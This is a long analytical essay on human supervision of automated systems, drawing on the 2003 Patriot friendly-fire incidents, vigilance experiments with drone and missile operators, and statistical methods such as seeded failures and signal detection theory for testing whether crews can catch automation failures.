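In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews used a system set up for heavy missile attacks but had very few missiles to shoot at. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, at least eight of them successful. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, and Patriot batteries shot down two of the aircraft, killing three crew members. The Board found that the batteries operated largely automatically and that operators had learned in training to trust the software.

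Two of the eleven engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft, although two aircraft in 41,000 sorties is only about one in 20,000. When real missiles are that rare, even a tiny error rate gives a crew good reason to question each alarm, but these crews had learned not to.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The fullest official account is *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry. The Patriot computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically but got no reply, probably because a power failure had disabled the Tornado's equipment without any warning in the cockpit. They had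 about a minute to decide, and fired. US investigators concluded that the crew had followed procedures and acted in perceived self-defence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The RAF board listed eight contributory factors. Patriot crews trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not concentrate on recognising false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little idea of what else was in the air. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types used worldwide, but the board thought they should have reflected the types Iraq was known to have. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

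A person therefore made this decision. Having the crew do more of the engagement by hand would have helped little, because nearly everything they knew about the target came from the same radar and the same unanswered query.

Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan write in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that in automatic mode the operator has about 15 seconds to reject a launch. This is probably the veto period, while the RAF's one minute is how long the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire at the Tornado. Neither leaves much time to check with another unit over a relayed radio.

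After the Tornado, commanders ordered the launchers put on standby, which let the system stay in automatic mode without firing until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks they wanted a second look before each launch. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, which the director either did not know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired a missile that destroyed a US Navy F-18. Commanders had given people back a decision, but in automatic mode the step that prepared a launcher also allowed it to fire.

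The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from its own controller. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves no time for such approval, so the rule in effect removed Patriot from the defence. Iraq fired no more missiles at the defended areas, so the danger of the rule never became apparent.

As remedies, the Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement and an Army briefing recommended manual operation, as reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). This is sound advice for aircraft, which usually give a crew more time to respond, but it does not solve the problem of ballistic missiles. Crews can practise ballistic missile engagements on simulated attacks while another battery covers the area.

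Simulation also has limits. Hawley says it is hard to train for the extreme situations in which people most need to intervene, and that Patriot training before 2003 relied too much on rote drills. The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to the training and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and may be inclined to see that warning confirmed, but the official findings on trust and training agree with this account.

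### One operator and several aircraft

When one person supervises several aircraft, taking manual control of one leaves nobody watching the others. Even without flying any by hand, a person can manage only a limited number. Cummings and Guerlain (2004) had operators supervise Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight through high-level instructions. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report that operators with 16 missiles performed significantly worse than those with 8 or 12, whether events came quickly or slowly.

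For much of a mission, however, these operators have too little to do. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, describes military drone missions as often monotonous, leaving operators tired, bored and easily distracted. Manual periods are supposed to prevent this state.

Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, studied low workload at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Volunteers sat in groups of three, and each supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. Hart obtained usable data from 30 volunteers. The vehicles searched an area, tracked the targets they found and attacked hostile ones. Software planned the vehicles' movements and prompted the operator to review the plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The volunteers could use books, phones and the internet, and video cameras recorded where their attention went.

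Over the four hours, participants were distracted 44% of the time on average and gave the task their full attention 34% of the time. The required work would have taken only about four and a half minutes, but they did about 27 minutes of work, mostly by choice. They did nearly the same amount however often the software prompted them. People with too little to do evidently look for something to do, and a designer can take advantage of that by offering them useful work.

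The extra work was linked to both better and worse results. According to Hart's statistical models, each additional ten minutes of work went with these changes:

- The search score improved by about 0.18 on a scale of 0 to 4.
- The score for destroying hostile targets improved by about 0.38 on a scale of 0 to 2.
- The share of time that the vehicles kept track of known targets fell by about 2.7 percentage points.

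Hart's explanation for the last result is that the software tracked targets best when operators left it alone, because each intervention interrupted its schedule. The two improvements are harder to interpret because identifying a target and approving a strike both counted as work. People who found more targets therefore had more to do, so their success may have produced some of the work. But the tracking result suggests that an operator can make a group of vehicles perform worse by intervening.

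*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio et al., 2013) appears to report the same experiment. The second-best participant scored only 1% below the best despite being distracted for almost a third of the session, because he returned to the task at regular intervals. Four of the top five were distracted more than a third of the time. Operators who check the task often enough may not need control returned to them.

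The same laboratory tested whether reminders could produce this pattern. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues had nine students supervise four vehicles in two four-hour sessions, one with chimes that became more and less frequent in a cycle. The chimes made no significant difference to performance or attention, but the students were distracted only 12% of the time, so there was little to improve. The most distracted student's attention followed the chimes, and he scored above the group's average with them and below it without them. One person's result is a reason for another experiment with people who find it hard to keep watching, as Mkrtchyan and colleagues proposed.

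In a trial of manual periods, the designer should record what happens to the other vehicles. Lost targets, plans waiting for approval and vehicles waiting for instructions would show that the returned task is taking attention the group needs. The designer would do better to return a task that concerns the whole group, such as choosing the next search areas, while software continues to steer.

### Overload and threat

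Taking a task back adds work, so it harms an operator who is already busy. The operator may neglect the returned task, which the software has stopped doing, or do it and neglect something else. The signs are unanswered handover requests, slower responses on several tasks at once, and contacts still unidentified when they are dangerously close.

In *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, de Greef and Arciszewski propose software that takes over work from a warship's command team. When the number and complexity of the aircraft and ships (contacts) the team is following suggest overload, the software handles some of them, then gives the work back when things are quieter. It also steps in on a single contact if the crew has missed a deadline, for example by failing to engage a hostile missile by a certain distance. Distance is a practical trigger because it converts into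 time. If a missile flies at 300 metres a second and the ship's defences need 20 seconds, the software must act while the missile is still 6 kilometres away.

De Greef and Arciszewski do not want to rely on operators to ask for relief, since an overloaded person would probably neglect the extra step. They also found that reaction time alone was of limited value as a measure of overload, so they combine performance with the number and type of contacts. A designer of manual periods could use the same measures to block a handover during overload, and schedule practice for the quiet stretch after the software has given work back.

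People also hurry under threat. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was coming for them and had learned to engage early. An operator who has just taken over a task has even less basis for waiting. Planned manual periods should therefore stop when the crew comes within range of enemy weapons, and a crew already working manually needs a quick way to return the task to the automation.

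### Steering over a delayed link

Someone who steers a remote aircraft by satellite sees the result of each movement late. A geostationary satellite is about 36,000 kilometres up. The command travels up to it and back down, and the picture makes the same trip in return, which takes almost half a second before any processing time is added.

A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose the pilot corrects a steering error at a rate proportional to the error he sees. Let *K* be the strength of the correction and *τ* the total delay, including the pilot's own reaction time. The error *e* then changes according to

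d*e*/d*t* = −*K* × *e*(*t* − *τ*)

The error dies away only if *K* × *τ* is less than π/2, or about 1.57. Above that limit, each correction arrives so late that it pushes the aircraft further off in the other direction. A pilot with a reaction delay of 0.3 seconds who keeps *K* × *τ* at half the limit has a *K* of about 2.6 per second. Adding 0.48 seconds of satellite delay raises *K* × *τ* to 2.0, and his corrections make the aircraft swing more and more widely. To get back to half the limit, he must reduce *K* to about 1.0 per second and correct errors much more slowly.

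Real aircraft are more complicated than this equation and usually have automatic stabilisation, but the direction of the effect is the same. In a simulator with the link's actual delay, the warning signs are corrections that alternate left and right and pilots who move the stick, then wait to see the result. Practising steering with that delay also teaches a different skill from flying directly.

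The operator can still take back decisions that tolerate the delay, such as the next heading, altitude or point on the route, while the autopilot on board holds the aircraft steady. If someone must land it by hand, a crew near the runway with a direct radio link is better placed to do so. If the link fails completely during a manual period, the aircraft must resume automatic flight without the confirmation that would be sensible in a cockpit, and the operator's display must show that it has done so.

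### Leaving the weapon release with the pilot

A designer can leave one part of a task with the operator permanently instead of handing the whole task back at intervals. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) tested this with 12 pilots in a simulator. The pilots steered, watched lights and gauges, and looked for ground targets. In some trials they did everything by hand. With full automation, the computer found each target, identified it and released the weapon. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot had to check the choice and fire.

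Pilots responded to the lights and gauges in 3.28 seconds on average with partial automation, in which they kept the firing decision, and 3.81 seconds with full automation. Keeping that decision therefore did not distract them from their other monitoring, and may have kept them more alert. It also leaves a person responsible for the most important act and avoids handovers that could go wrong. Hancock concluded that pilots should keep control of weapon release.

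The advantage was small and uncertain. Hancock's statistics suggest the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about one second, and neither kind of automation differed significantly from fully manual work on this measure. Pilots steered more accurately with full automation than with partial automation, so which is better depends on which task matters more. The average errors printed for manual and automated steering also contradict Hancock's statement that automation improved steering.

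In the fully automated trial, the pilots knew they would have to report how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly, and keeping count may have slowed their responses to the gauges. The automated trials lasted only six minutes each, and the pilots responded to nearly every light and gauge, so the experiment shows little about an operator eight hours into a mission. Giving a person the firing decision also protects no one if that person simply accepts the computer's identification, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado.

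### Intermediate degrees of automation

Hawley's main criticism of Patriot's automatic mode is that it is almost all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement. Intermediate control would add such points. Endsley and Kiris recommended intermediate control because people who still make some of the decisions understand the situation better.

The system needs a default action for when the operator does not respond. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *M* the harm if a real missile gets through and *F* the harm of shooting down a friendly aircraft. If the operator does nothing, a system that waits for consent causes an average harm of *p* × *M*, and one that fires unless someone vetoes it causes (1 − *p*) × *F*. Firing by default therefore causes less harm on average when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *F*.

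In 2003, nine of the ten targets that Patriot engaged as ballistic missiles were in fact ballistic missiles. With *p* at 0.9, firing by default does less harm unless losing a friendly aircraft is more than nine times as bad as letting a missile through. The official summaries include only one engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile, and the target was the Tornado, a friendly aircraft. That suggests waiting for the operator's consent in such cases. These counts are far too small to set a policy, but they illustrate why one mode should not cover every kind of target.

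Designers of combat aircraft are trying a version in which the software offers to take over. Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, come from the defence company Thales, the French air force academy's research centre and the US Air Force Research Laboratory. In their simulator, a person flies a Rafale fighter, strikes ground targets, refuels in flight and uses information from a drone. The pilot flies with no assistance, with an autopilot to switch on at will, or with an AI that recommends taking over the altitude and heading, which the pilot can accept or refuse. Their pilot study gave these averages:

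| Measure | No assistance | Autopilot | AI recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Missed strikes | 33% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Workload rating, out of 20 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Alertness rating, out of 5 | 2.75 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

The alertness figure is the most interesting here, because automation usually makes people less alert, and having to answer a recommendation may keep the pilot involved. But the flights always ran in the same order (no assistance, autopilot, AI), repeated once, with largely the same mission, so practice favoured the AI. The missed-strike figures are also consistent with 8, 3 and 2 targets out of 24, which would make the AI's advantage over the ordinary autopilot a single target. Paul and colleagues say their system could also let the AI act without the pilot's choice when time is very short, which would bring back the difficulties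 of the Patriot's automatic mode.

A general weakness of intermediate control is that operators can come to approve proposals as a formality. Planting false proposals, as in the missile drills above, would reveal this.

### Showing what the automation is doing

The F-18 might have survived if the tactical director's display had warned that returning the launchers to ready would cause an immediate launch. A display can give operators such information continuously, without adding a task or a handover. For aircraft, Vogl and colleagues cite an experimental display that predicts the flight path and the automation's next state, and recommend predictions of this kind.

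Better displays can also lower vigilance. In another experiment in their review, by Sadler and colleagues (2016), a NASA flight planner's explanations of its recommendations increased pilots' trust and reduced their need to verify them. That saves effort when the planner is right, but wrong recommendations get less scrutiny. A display for supervisors should therefore draw attention to the doubtful parts of a conclusion. In the Tornado's case, it could have shown that a missing reply might mean broken equipment, and how closely the flight path also fitted an aircraft coming in to land.

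Too much detail also causes problems. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe two displays for matching missiles to missions. Military users found the detailed one too much work but thought the simpler graphical one left out information they needed.

Researchers disagree about how much display design can help. According to Wohleber, Hancock blames much of the vigilance decrement on dull laboratory displays that take away people's sense of control, while Warm and colleagues think that moving people from control to supervision makes the decrement more likely however good the display is. The complacency experiments fit neither view well, because people supervising the same gauges did well when they had no other task.

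### Dividing duties within a crew

If two people share the work, one can take a task back while the other watches everything else. This removes the most serious objection to giving manual periods to operators of several aircraft. Crews can also take turns at monitoring, changing over after about 20 minutes, by which time monitoring had already declined in the Navy simulations. Taking turns is the simplest alternative to try because it needs no new software.

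But a second person is a useful check only if they judge independently. In 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan write that the second fighter pilot backed up the leader's identification of the helicopters as Iraqi despite being unsure. The crew of a control aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area but never told the fighters about them. The F-18 was lost after a similar failure to share information, when the director who gave the order was wrong about which mode the batteries were in.

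De Greef and Arciszewski's design suggests one way to keep judgements separate. The person and the computer assess each contact independently, and the system raises an alert when their assessments differ. Two crew members could do the same by recording their identifications before seeing each other's. This takes time. It also works poorly if both rely on the same faulty sensor, so the second person needs a different source, such as the flight schedule or a radio link to another unit.

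### Designing without a human backup

Hawley accepts that the system has to work almost alone when many ballistic missiles attack at once. It should then be designed as though nobody will intervene. In Hawley's experience with Patriot, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever is written in its manual. Designers who don't assume a human backup have to put protection elsewhere. The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the identification equipment and giving returning aircraft safe corridors. The RAF recommended that every aircraft test its identification equipment with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every way the equipment can fail.

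It is difficult to prove that the system is good enough. Testers would need to observe about 123,000 sorties without an error to be 95% confident that it misidentifies fewer than one friendly sortie in 41,000. That is three times as many sorties as the coalition flew in the whole campaign. A change to the software would reopen the question. Simulation can supply the additional sorties, but only for situations that somebody thought to simulate, and Patriot's errors tended to come from situations that nobody had anticipated.

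People still make decisions under such a design, but they make them earlier. US policy, which Paul and colleagues quote, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". When a system is too fast for people to supervise each launch, they exercise that judgement by choosing where and when it may fire and what it may treat as a target. The RAF board's complaint about the missile criteria concerned such a decision, which somebody could have made without time pressure before the first battery deployed.

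## Testing whether the scheme works

When a person remains the backup, a designer can test a scheme for periodically returning control once it is running, but must first decide what the crew has to catch.

### What the crew has to catch

Gan and Gan, who study people checking work alongside an automated checker, recommend specifying the kind of error, the deadline for detecting it and the information people would still have without the automation. For a cockpit, the specification might read: "The altitude hold disengages in cruise without a warning. The pilot must notice and correct this using the ordinary flight instruments before the aircraft is 300 feet from the altitude it was holding."

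An aircraft drifting at 500 feet a minute reaches a 300-foot limit in 36 seconds. A pilot who notices the failure after 35 seconds has too little time to correct it, so the tester should count a miss.

The test must also remove everything the real failure would remove. If the fault that disengages the altitude hold would also silence the altitude alert, the alert must be off during the test. Gan and Gan add that automation may fail because the work has drifted outside the conditions the automation was validated for, so the test should include unfamiliar cases.

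### Planting failures

Real failures are too rare to test a crew with, so testers plant their own, called seeded failures. Testers can score every response because they know where each fault is and have verified that the other cases are clean. The score covers only the kinds of failure the testers thought to plant.

Airport security has used this method on a large scale. In threat image projection, software inserts an image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button if they see something suspicious, and the system immediately tells them whether it had planted an image. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The target was to plant an image in about 3% of bags.

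Buser and colleagues asked how many planted images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication, required 93 to 189 images per person, depending on the half-year. A reliability of 0.8, which they recommend before a score has consequences for someone's job, required 159 to 324.

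The required number grew because screeners were catching more of the images, which left less difference between the best screeners and the others. A test made of easy failures is therefore poor at telling operators apart. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

The researchers then compared screeners' scores on planted images with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of catching the auditor. But screeners caught 79% of the covert items, a lower rate than for planted images. Some planted images look artificial, and screeners may recognise images they have seen before. Scores on seeded failures are therefore better for comparing people than for predicting how many real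 failures they will catch.

Few crews could meet these numbers in normal work. A pilot who flew 15 flights a month, with one seeded failure on each, would need almost seven months to reach 100. Simulators can supply failures faster and more safely, because a planted fault in a working aircraft could distract the crew from a real one. An airline can still judge a whole fleet from a few failures per pilot.

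Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it projected none. A crew used to deliberately introduced failures might likewise dismiss a real one as a test, so crews should be instructed to treat every failure as real.

### Measuring sensitivity

An operator who reported a failure every few seconds would have a perfect detection rate and be useless. Signal detection theory deals with this by separating the ability to tell faulty cases from clean ones from the readiness to report a fault. The sensitivity index, d′, measures the ability:

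d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the detection rate, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean cases that the operator reports as faulty. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50%, 1.282 for 90% and −1.645 for 5%. A d′ of 0 means the operator cannot tell faulty cases from clean ones.

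An operator who catches 50% of failures and raises false alarms on 5% of clean cases has a d′ of 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. Catching 90% at the same false-alarm rate requires a d′ of 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.93.

Clean cases are easy to count when the operator judges separate items, such as bags. For continuous monitoring, the tester can divide fault-free time into windows, each the length of the response deadline. With a 10-second deadline, 100 clean windows take about 17 minutes. If an operator catches every fault, z for the hit rate is infinite, so testers usually replace the 100% with 1 − 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of faults. Twenty hits out of twenty then count as 97.5%.

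The number of cases determines how precisely a test measures d′. Let *H* be the hit rate, *F* the false-alarm rate, *n*₁ the number of faulty cases and *n*₀ the number of clean ones. A standard approximation is

variance of d′ = *H*(1 − *H*) ÷ (*n*₁ × φ(z(*H*))²) + *F*(1 − *F*) ÷ (*n*₀ × φ(z(*F*))²)

where φ is the height of the normal curve. With 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, the operator who catches 50% at 5% false alarms has a variance of 0.016 + 0.045, or about 0.06. The standard error is its square root, about 0.25. Most of the uncertainty comes from the clean cases, because false alarms are rare and the test observes only about five of them.

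| Faulty cases | Clean cases | Standard error of d′ | 95% range for detection, at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.25 | 31% to 69% |
| 400 | 100 | 0.22 | 33% to 67% |
| 100 | 400 | 0.16 | 37% to 63% |
| 20 | 400 | 0.30 | 28% to 72% |

Since clean cases cost a tester much less than planted faults, adding them is the cheapest way to improve the test.

Two tests of the same operator can reliably show only a large improvement. With 100 faulty and 100 clean cases in each test, the true d′ has to rise by about 1.0 to give an 80% chance of a significant difference. This is equivalent to detection rising from 50% to about 84%. Averaging over ten operators reduces the detectable rise to about 0.3, or from 50% to 62% detection, if all of them improve by the same amount. It is therefore realistic to judge a scheme for a group of operators, but seldom for one person.

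### Why a test with many failures flatters a crew

People become less willing to report a target when they rarely encounter one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, in which people look for a target in a picture. They compared conditions where 40% to 60% of the pictures contained the target with conditions where at most 30% did, usually 2% to 5%. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.80 standard deviations. Their sensitivity differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

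Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ reliably from novices. The largest shifts came from the smallest studies, so the true average may be below 1.80, but it would have to be far lower to be unimportant.

A crew can therefore pass a test that contains many failures and then miss many in service, without losing any ability to detect them. A crew that catches 90% of seeded failures and raises false alarms on 5% of clean cases has a d′ of 2.926. In service, where failures almost never occur, the crew might report one only when nearly certain, so that its false-alarm rate falls to 0.5%. With the same d′, it would then catch 64% of failures, or 43% if the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1%. These false-alarm rates are invented, but the effect is large in experiments too. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage task in which misses increased fourfold when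 the share of bags with a target was reduced from 50% to 1%.

People in search experiments have to judge every picture, but an operator supervising automation may also stop looking, which lowers d′ itself. If the crew above looked at the instruments only half the time, it would catch 45% of failures with 2.5% false alarms, and its d′ would fall to 1.83. Measuring both rates helps a designer find the cause of a low detection rate. A lower d′ suggests that the crew is not looking or does not understand what it sees, while an unchanged d′ with fewer reports of any kind suggests that the crew has become reluctant to report.

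People usually handle a first failure worse than later ones, so a tester should also plant one unannounced failure after a long period without failures and count only each person's first response. If 20 of 30 pilots catch the failure, the detection rate is 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from 47% to 83%. The tester should report this result separately from results of tests with frequent failures.

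Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people learned after every picture whether they were right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. In a measurement session, testers should therefore withhold the scores until the end.

Seeding failures also changes the crew's behaviour, because it makes failures less rare. Airports use threat image projection partly for this reason. The benefit may disappear when the seeding stops, so a designer comparing crews with and without manual periods must give both the same number of seeded failures. Seeding is also not guaranteed to work. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting extra targets did not improve sensitivity over screening every case twice.

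### Comparing before, during and after

To measure a recovery effect, the designer needs detection rates from before, during and after the manual period, and a comparison group that monitors the automation throughout. A recovery can appear only in the rate after the manual period, when the automation is back on, because the rate during the manual period measures how well people do the task by hand.

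The size of the recovery is the change in the manual-period group minus the change in the comparison group. In the main Navy experiment, both groups caught about 35% at first. Afterwards, the manual-period group caught 60% and the comparison group 30%, so the recovery was (60 − 35) − (30 − 35), or 30 percentage points. Without the comparison group, the designer would have calculated 25 points and missed the further decline that the manual period prevented. In other experiments, practice could improve the comparison group's performance, and the before-and-after difference would then overstate the recovery.

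The "after" measurement should cover the whole interval until the next manual period, because a ten-minute benefit does little for a crew that will monitor for an hour. The seeded failures before and after must also be equally difficult, which the tester can arrange by reversing the order of the two sets for half the crews.

Assigning crews to the groups at random helps prevent the keenest crews from being concentrated in the scheme. The comparison group should also get a break or a reminder of the same length, so that the test isolates the effect of the manual work.

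Schemes that return control according to performance or brain signals also need a yoked group, whose switches follow another operator's schedule, as in the experiment by Prinzel and colleagues. If the yoked operators perform equally well, the designer can replace the trigger with a fixed schedule. When comparing operator-chosen switches with computer-controlled ones, the tester can show a warning shortly before each computer-controlled switch so that people expect both kinds, as Hilburn and colleagues did in Morrison's collection.

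An airline that intends to give every crew manual periods can still run a fair test by starting the crews in random order. During the rollout, it compares the crews that have started with those still waiting. Gan and Gan propose this design, called a stepped wedge, for studying automated checkers. The share of crews in the scheme rises over time, so the analysis has to allow for anything else that changes over those months, such as a new simulator syllabus.

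### How much skill to hold in reserve

Testing for lasting skill requires a different target, because the crew may have to work without automation for longer than one flight. New training would take time to help, and existing skill could fade before then. Gan and Gan calculate how much skill an organisation must hold until help arrives when the automation fails to meet its detection target.

Skill is measured here by the square of d′, because under the usual assumptions the squares add up across independent sources of evidence. Someone without special training might have a squared d′ of 0.25. An operator who catches 50% of signals with a 5% false-alarm rate has a squared d′ of 2.71, so training has contributed 2.46. Catching 90% at the same false-alarm rate requires a contribution of 8.31, more than three times as much.

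Let *q* be the share of skill that survives each period and *L* the number of periods before new training counts. If no other help arrives, then

starting skill = required skill ÷ *q*^(*L* − 1)

With *q* = 0.9 and *L* = 4, the existing skill has to last for the present period and the next three. An organisation that started with exactly the required skill would have 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 of it in the next three periods. To have enough in the last period, it must start with 1 ÷ 0.729, or 1.372, times the requirement.

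Operators who caught 90% of failures when the automation was lost would catch about 81% in the last period. Operators who started at 1.372 times the requirement would catch 96% at first and 90% in the last period. The crew therefore needs to exceed its target before the automation is lost in order to meet it later. The margin can be smaller if trainees are already due to finish training, or if doing the task by hand during the outage keeps the skill up.

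The multiplier of 1.372 was calculated from an assumed rate of loss, which no study has measured for any crew. An organisation can estimate *q* by retesting people after different intervals, but small tests will not show the loss over one period. In Gan and Gan's example, the loss is 0.37 on the squared scale, while a test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases has a standard error of about 0.8. Random error in the scores also makes skill seem to fade faster than it does. Using longer intervals, testing more cases and pooling results over many people all help.

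### Why better automation can lead to less skill

Gan and Gan also argue that an organisation with better automation may choose to keep less human skill. The argument assumes that people's skill helps to catch errors both while the automation works and after it fails. Once the automation catches nearly all errors, more skill prevents few additional errors, so paying for practice looks like poor value.

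Their detection model makes this concrete. Take people with no special training and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and add one unit of skill on the squared scale:

- With a weak checker, detection rises from 47% to 59%.
- With a strong checker, it rises from 99.1% to 99.4%.
- With no checker, it rises from 13% to 30%.

The unit of skill is worth most when the checker has failed, but an organisation that expects few failures gives that benefit little weight. Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that bear the full cost of undetected errors and choose how much practice to pay for:

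| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while checker works | Detection when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These results come from a simulation in which Gan and Gan chose the costs and rates of skill loss for illustration. They show that the mechanism can produce a large effect, but not how large the effect is in any real organisation. The colonoscopy and airline studies are consistent with the mechanism but did not examine why skill was lower.

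The organisation with the best checker is also not making a mistake by its own standards. Over a long simulated history, it misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the weakest checker misses 15.0%. But when the checkers fail, it misses 41.3% and the other misses 23.0%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm an error does during a failure. In the simulation, requiring the organisation with the best checker to keep enough skill to catch half of the errors during any failure would raise its total cost by about 15%.

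Gan and Gan's argument can fail where experts get more out of a tool than novices do, because a better tool then makes expertise more valuable. The result also reverses in their model when the limits on false alarms are very strict and the checker is weak. An organisation can check by testing the same people with and without the automation. If the automation adds more to the squared d′ of skilled people than to that of unskilled people, the conclusion may not apply. Whether or not it applies, designers have to test crews with the automation off, because with it on, the organisation that had kept the least skill would score best.

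### Results that only look like success

Averaging detection over the whole session would have made Jones's five-minute manual periods look effective, because detection improved during them, even though they produced no recovery effect.

A higher detection rate may mean only that people have become more willing to report failures, which would also produce more false alarms. In their account of the main Navy experiment, Parasuraman and his co-authors give detection rates but no false-alarm rates. If the comparison group caught 30% of failures and raised false alarms in 5% of cases without a failure, the other groups could have caught 60% with no gain in sensitivity by raising false alarms in 19% of those cases.

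Research on rare targets gives some reason to suspect such a shift. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, researchers tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, and only one worked. It inserted bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, between long stretches of rare ones without feedback. The bursts resemble a manual period full of malfunctions, and they also increased false alarms.

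More false alarms can be acceptable if checking each one takes only a glance at another instrument. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation caught 79% of errors with the intermediate checker and 50% without it, but it had to accept 20% false alarms instead of 5%. A designer should know both rates before making that choice. A crew that raises many false alarms may also start to ignore its own suspicions.

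Pilots arrive at a simulator session expecting something to go wrong. The airport screeners also knew they were being tested with planted images, which may partly explain why they did better on those than on the covert tests. Telling operators that tests will happen, but not when, is fair to them and keeps their expectation of a test low at any given moment. Occasional covert tests can then show how far the regular scores overstate performance.

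A record of completed manual periods shows that operators had the task, but it doesn't measure their skill. A recency rule may have the same limitation if it only counts activity. Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor operators' rules by combining a minimum amount of unaided work with regular unaided tests and a supervised return for anyone who falls short. The organisation would set the minimum by finding out how much practice people need to meet the detection target. If operators with twice as many manual periods score no better on unaided tests, the designer should change what operators do in those periods before adding more.
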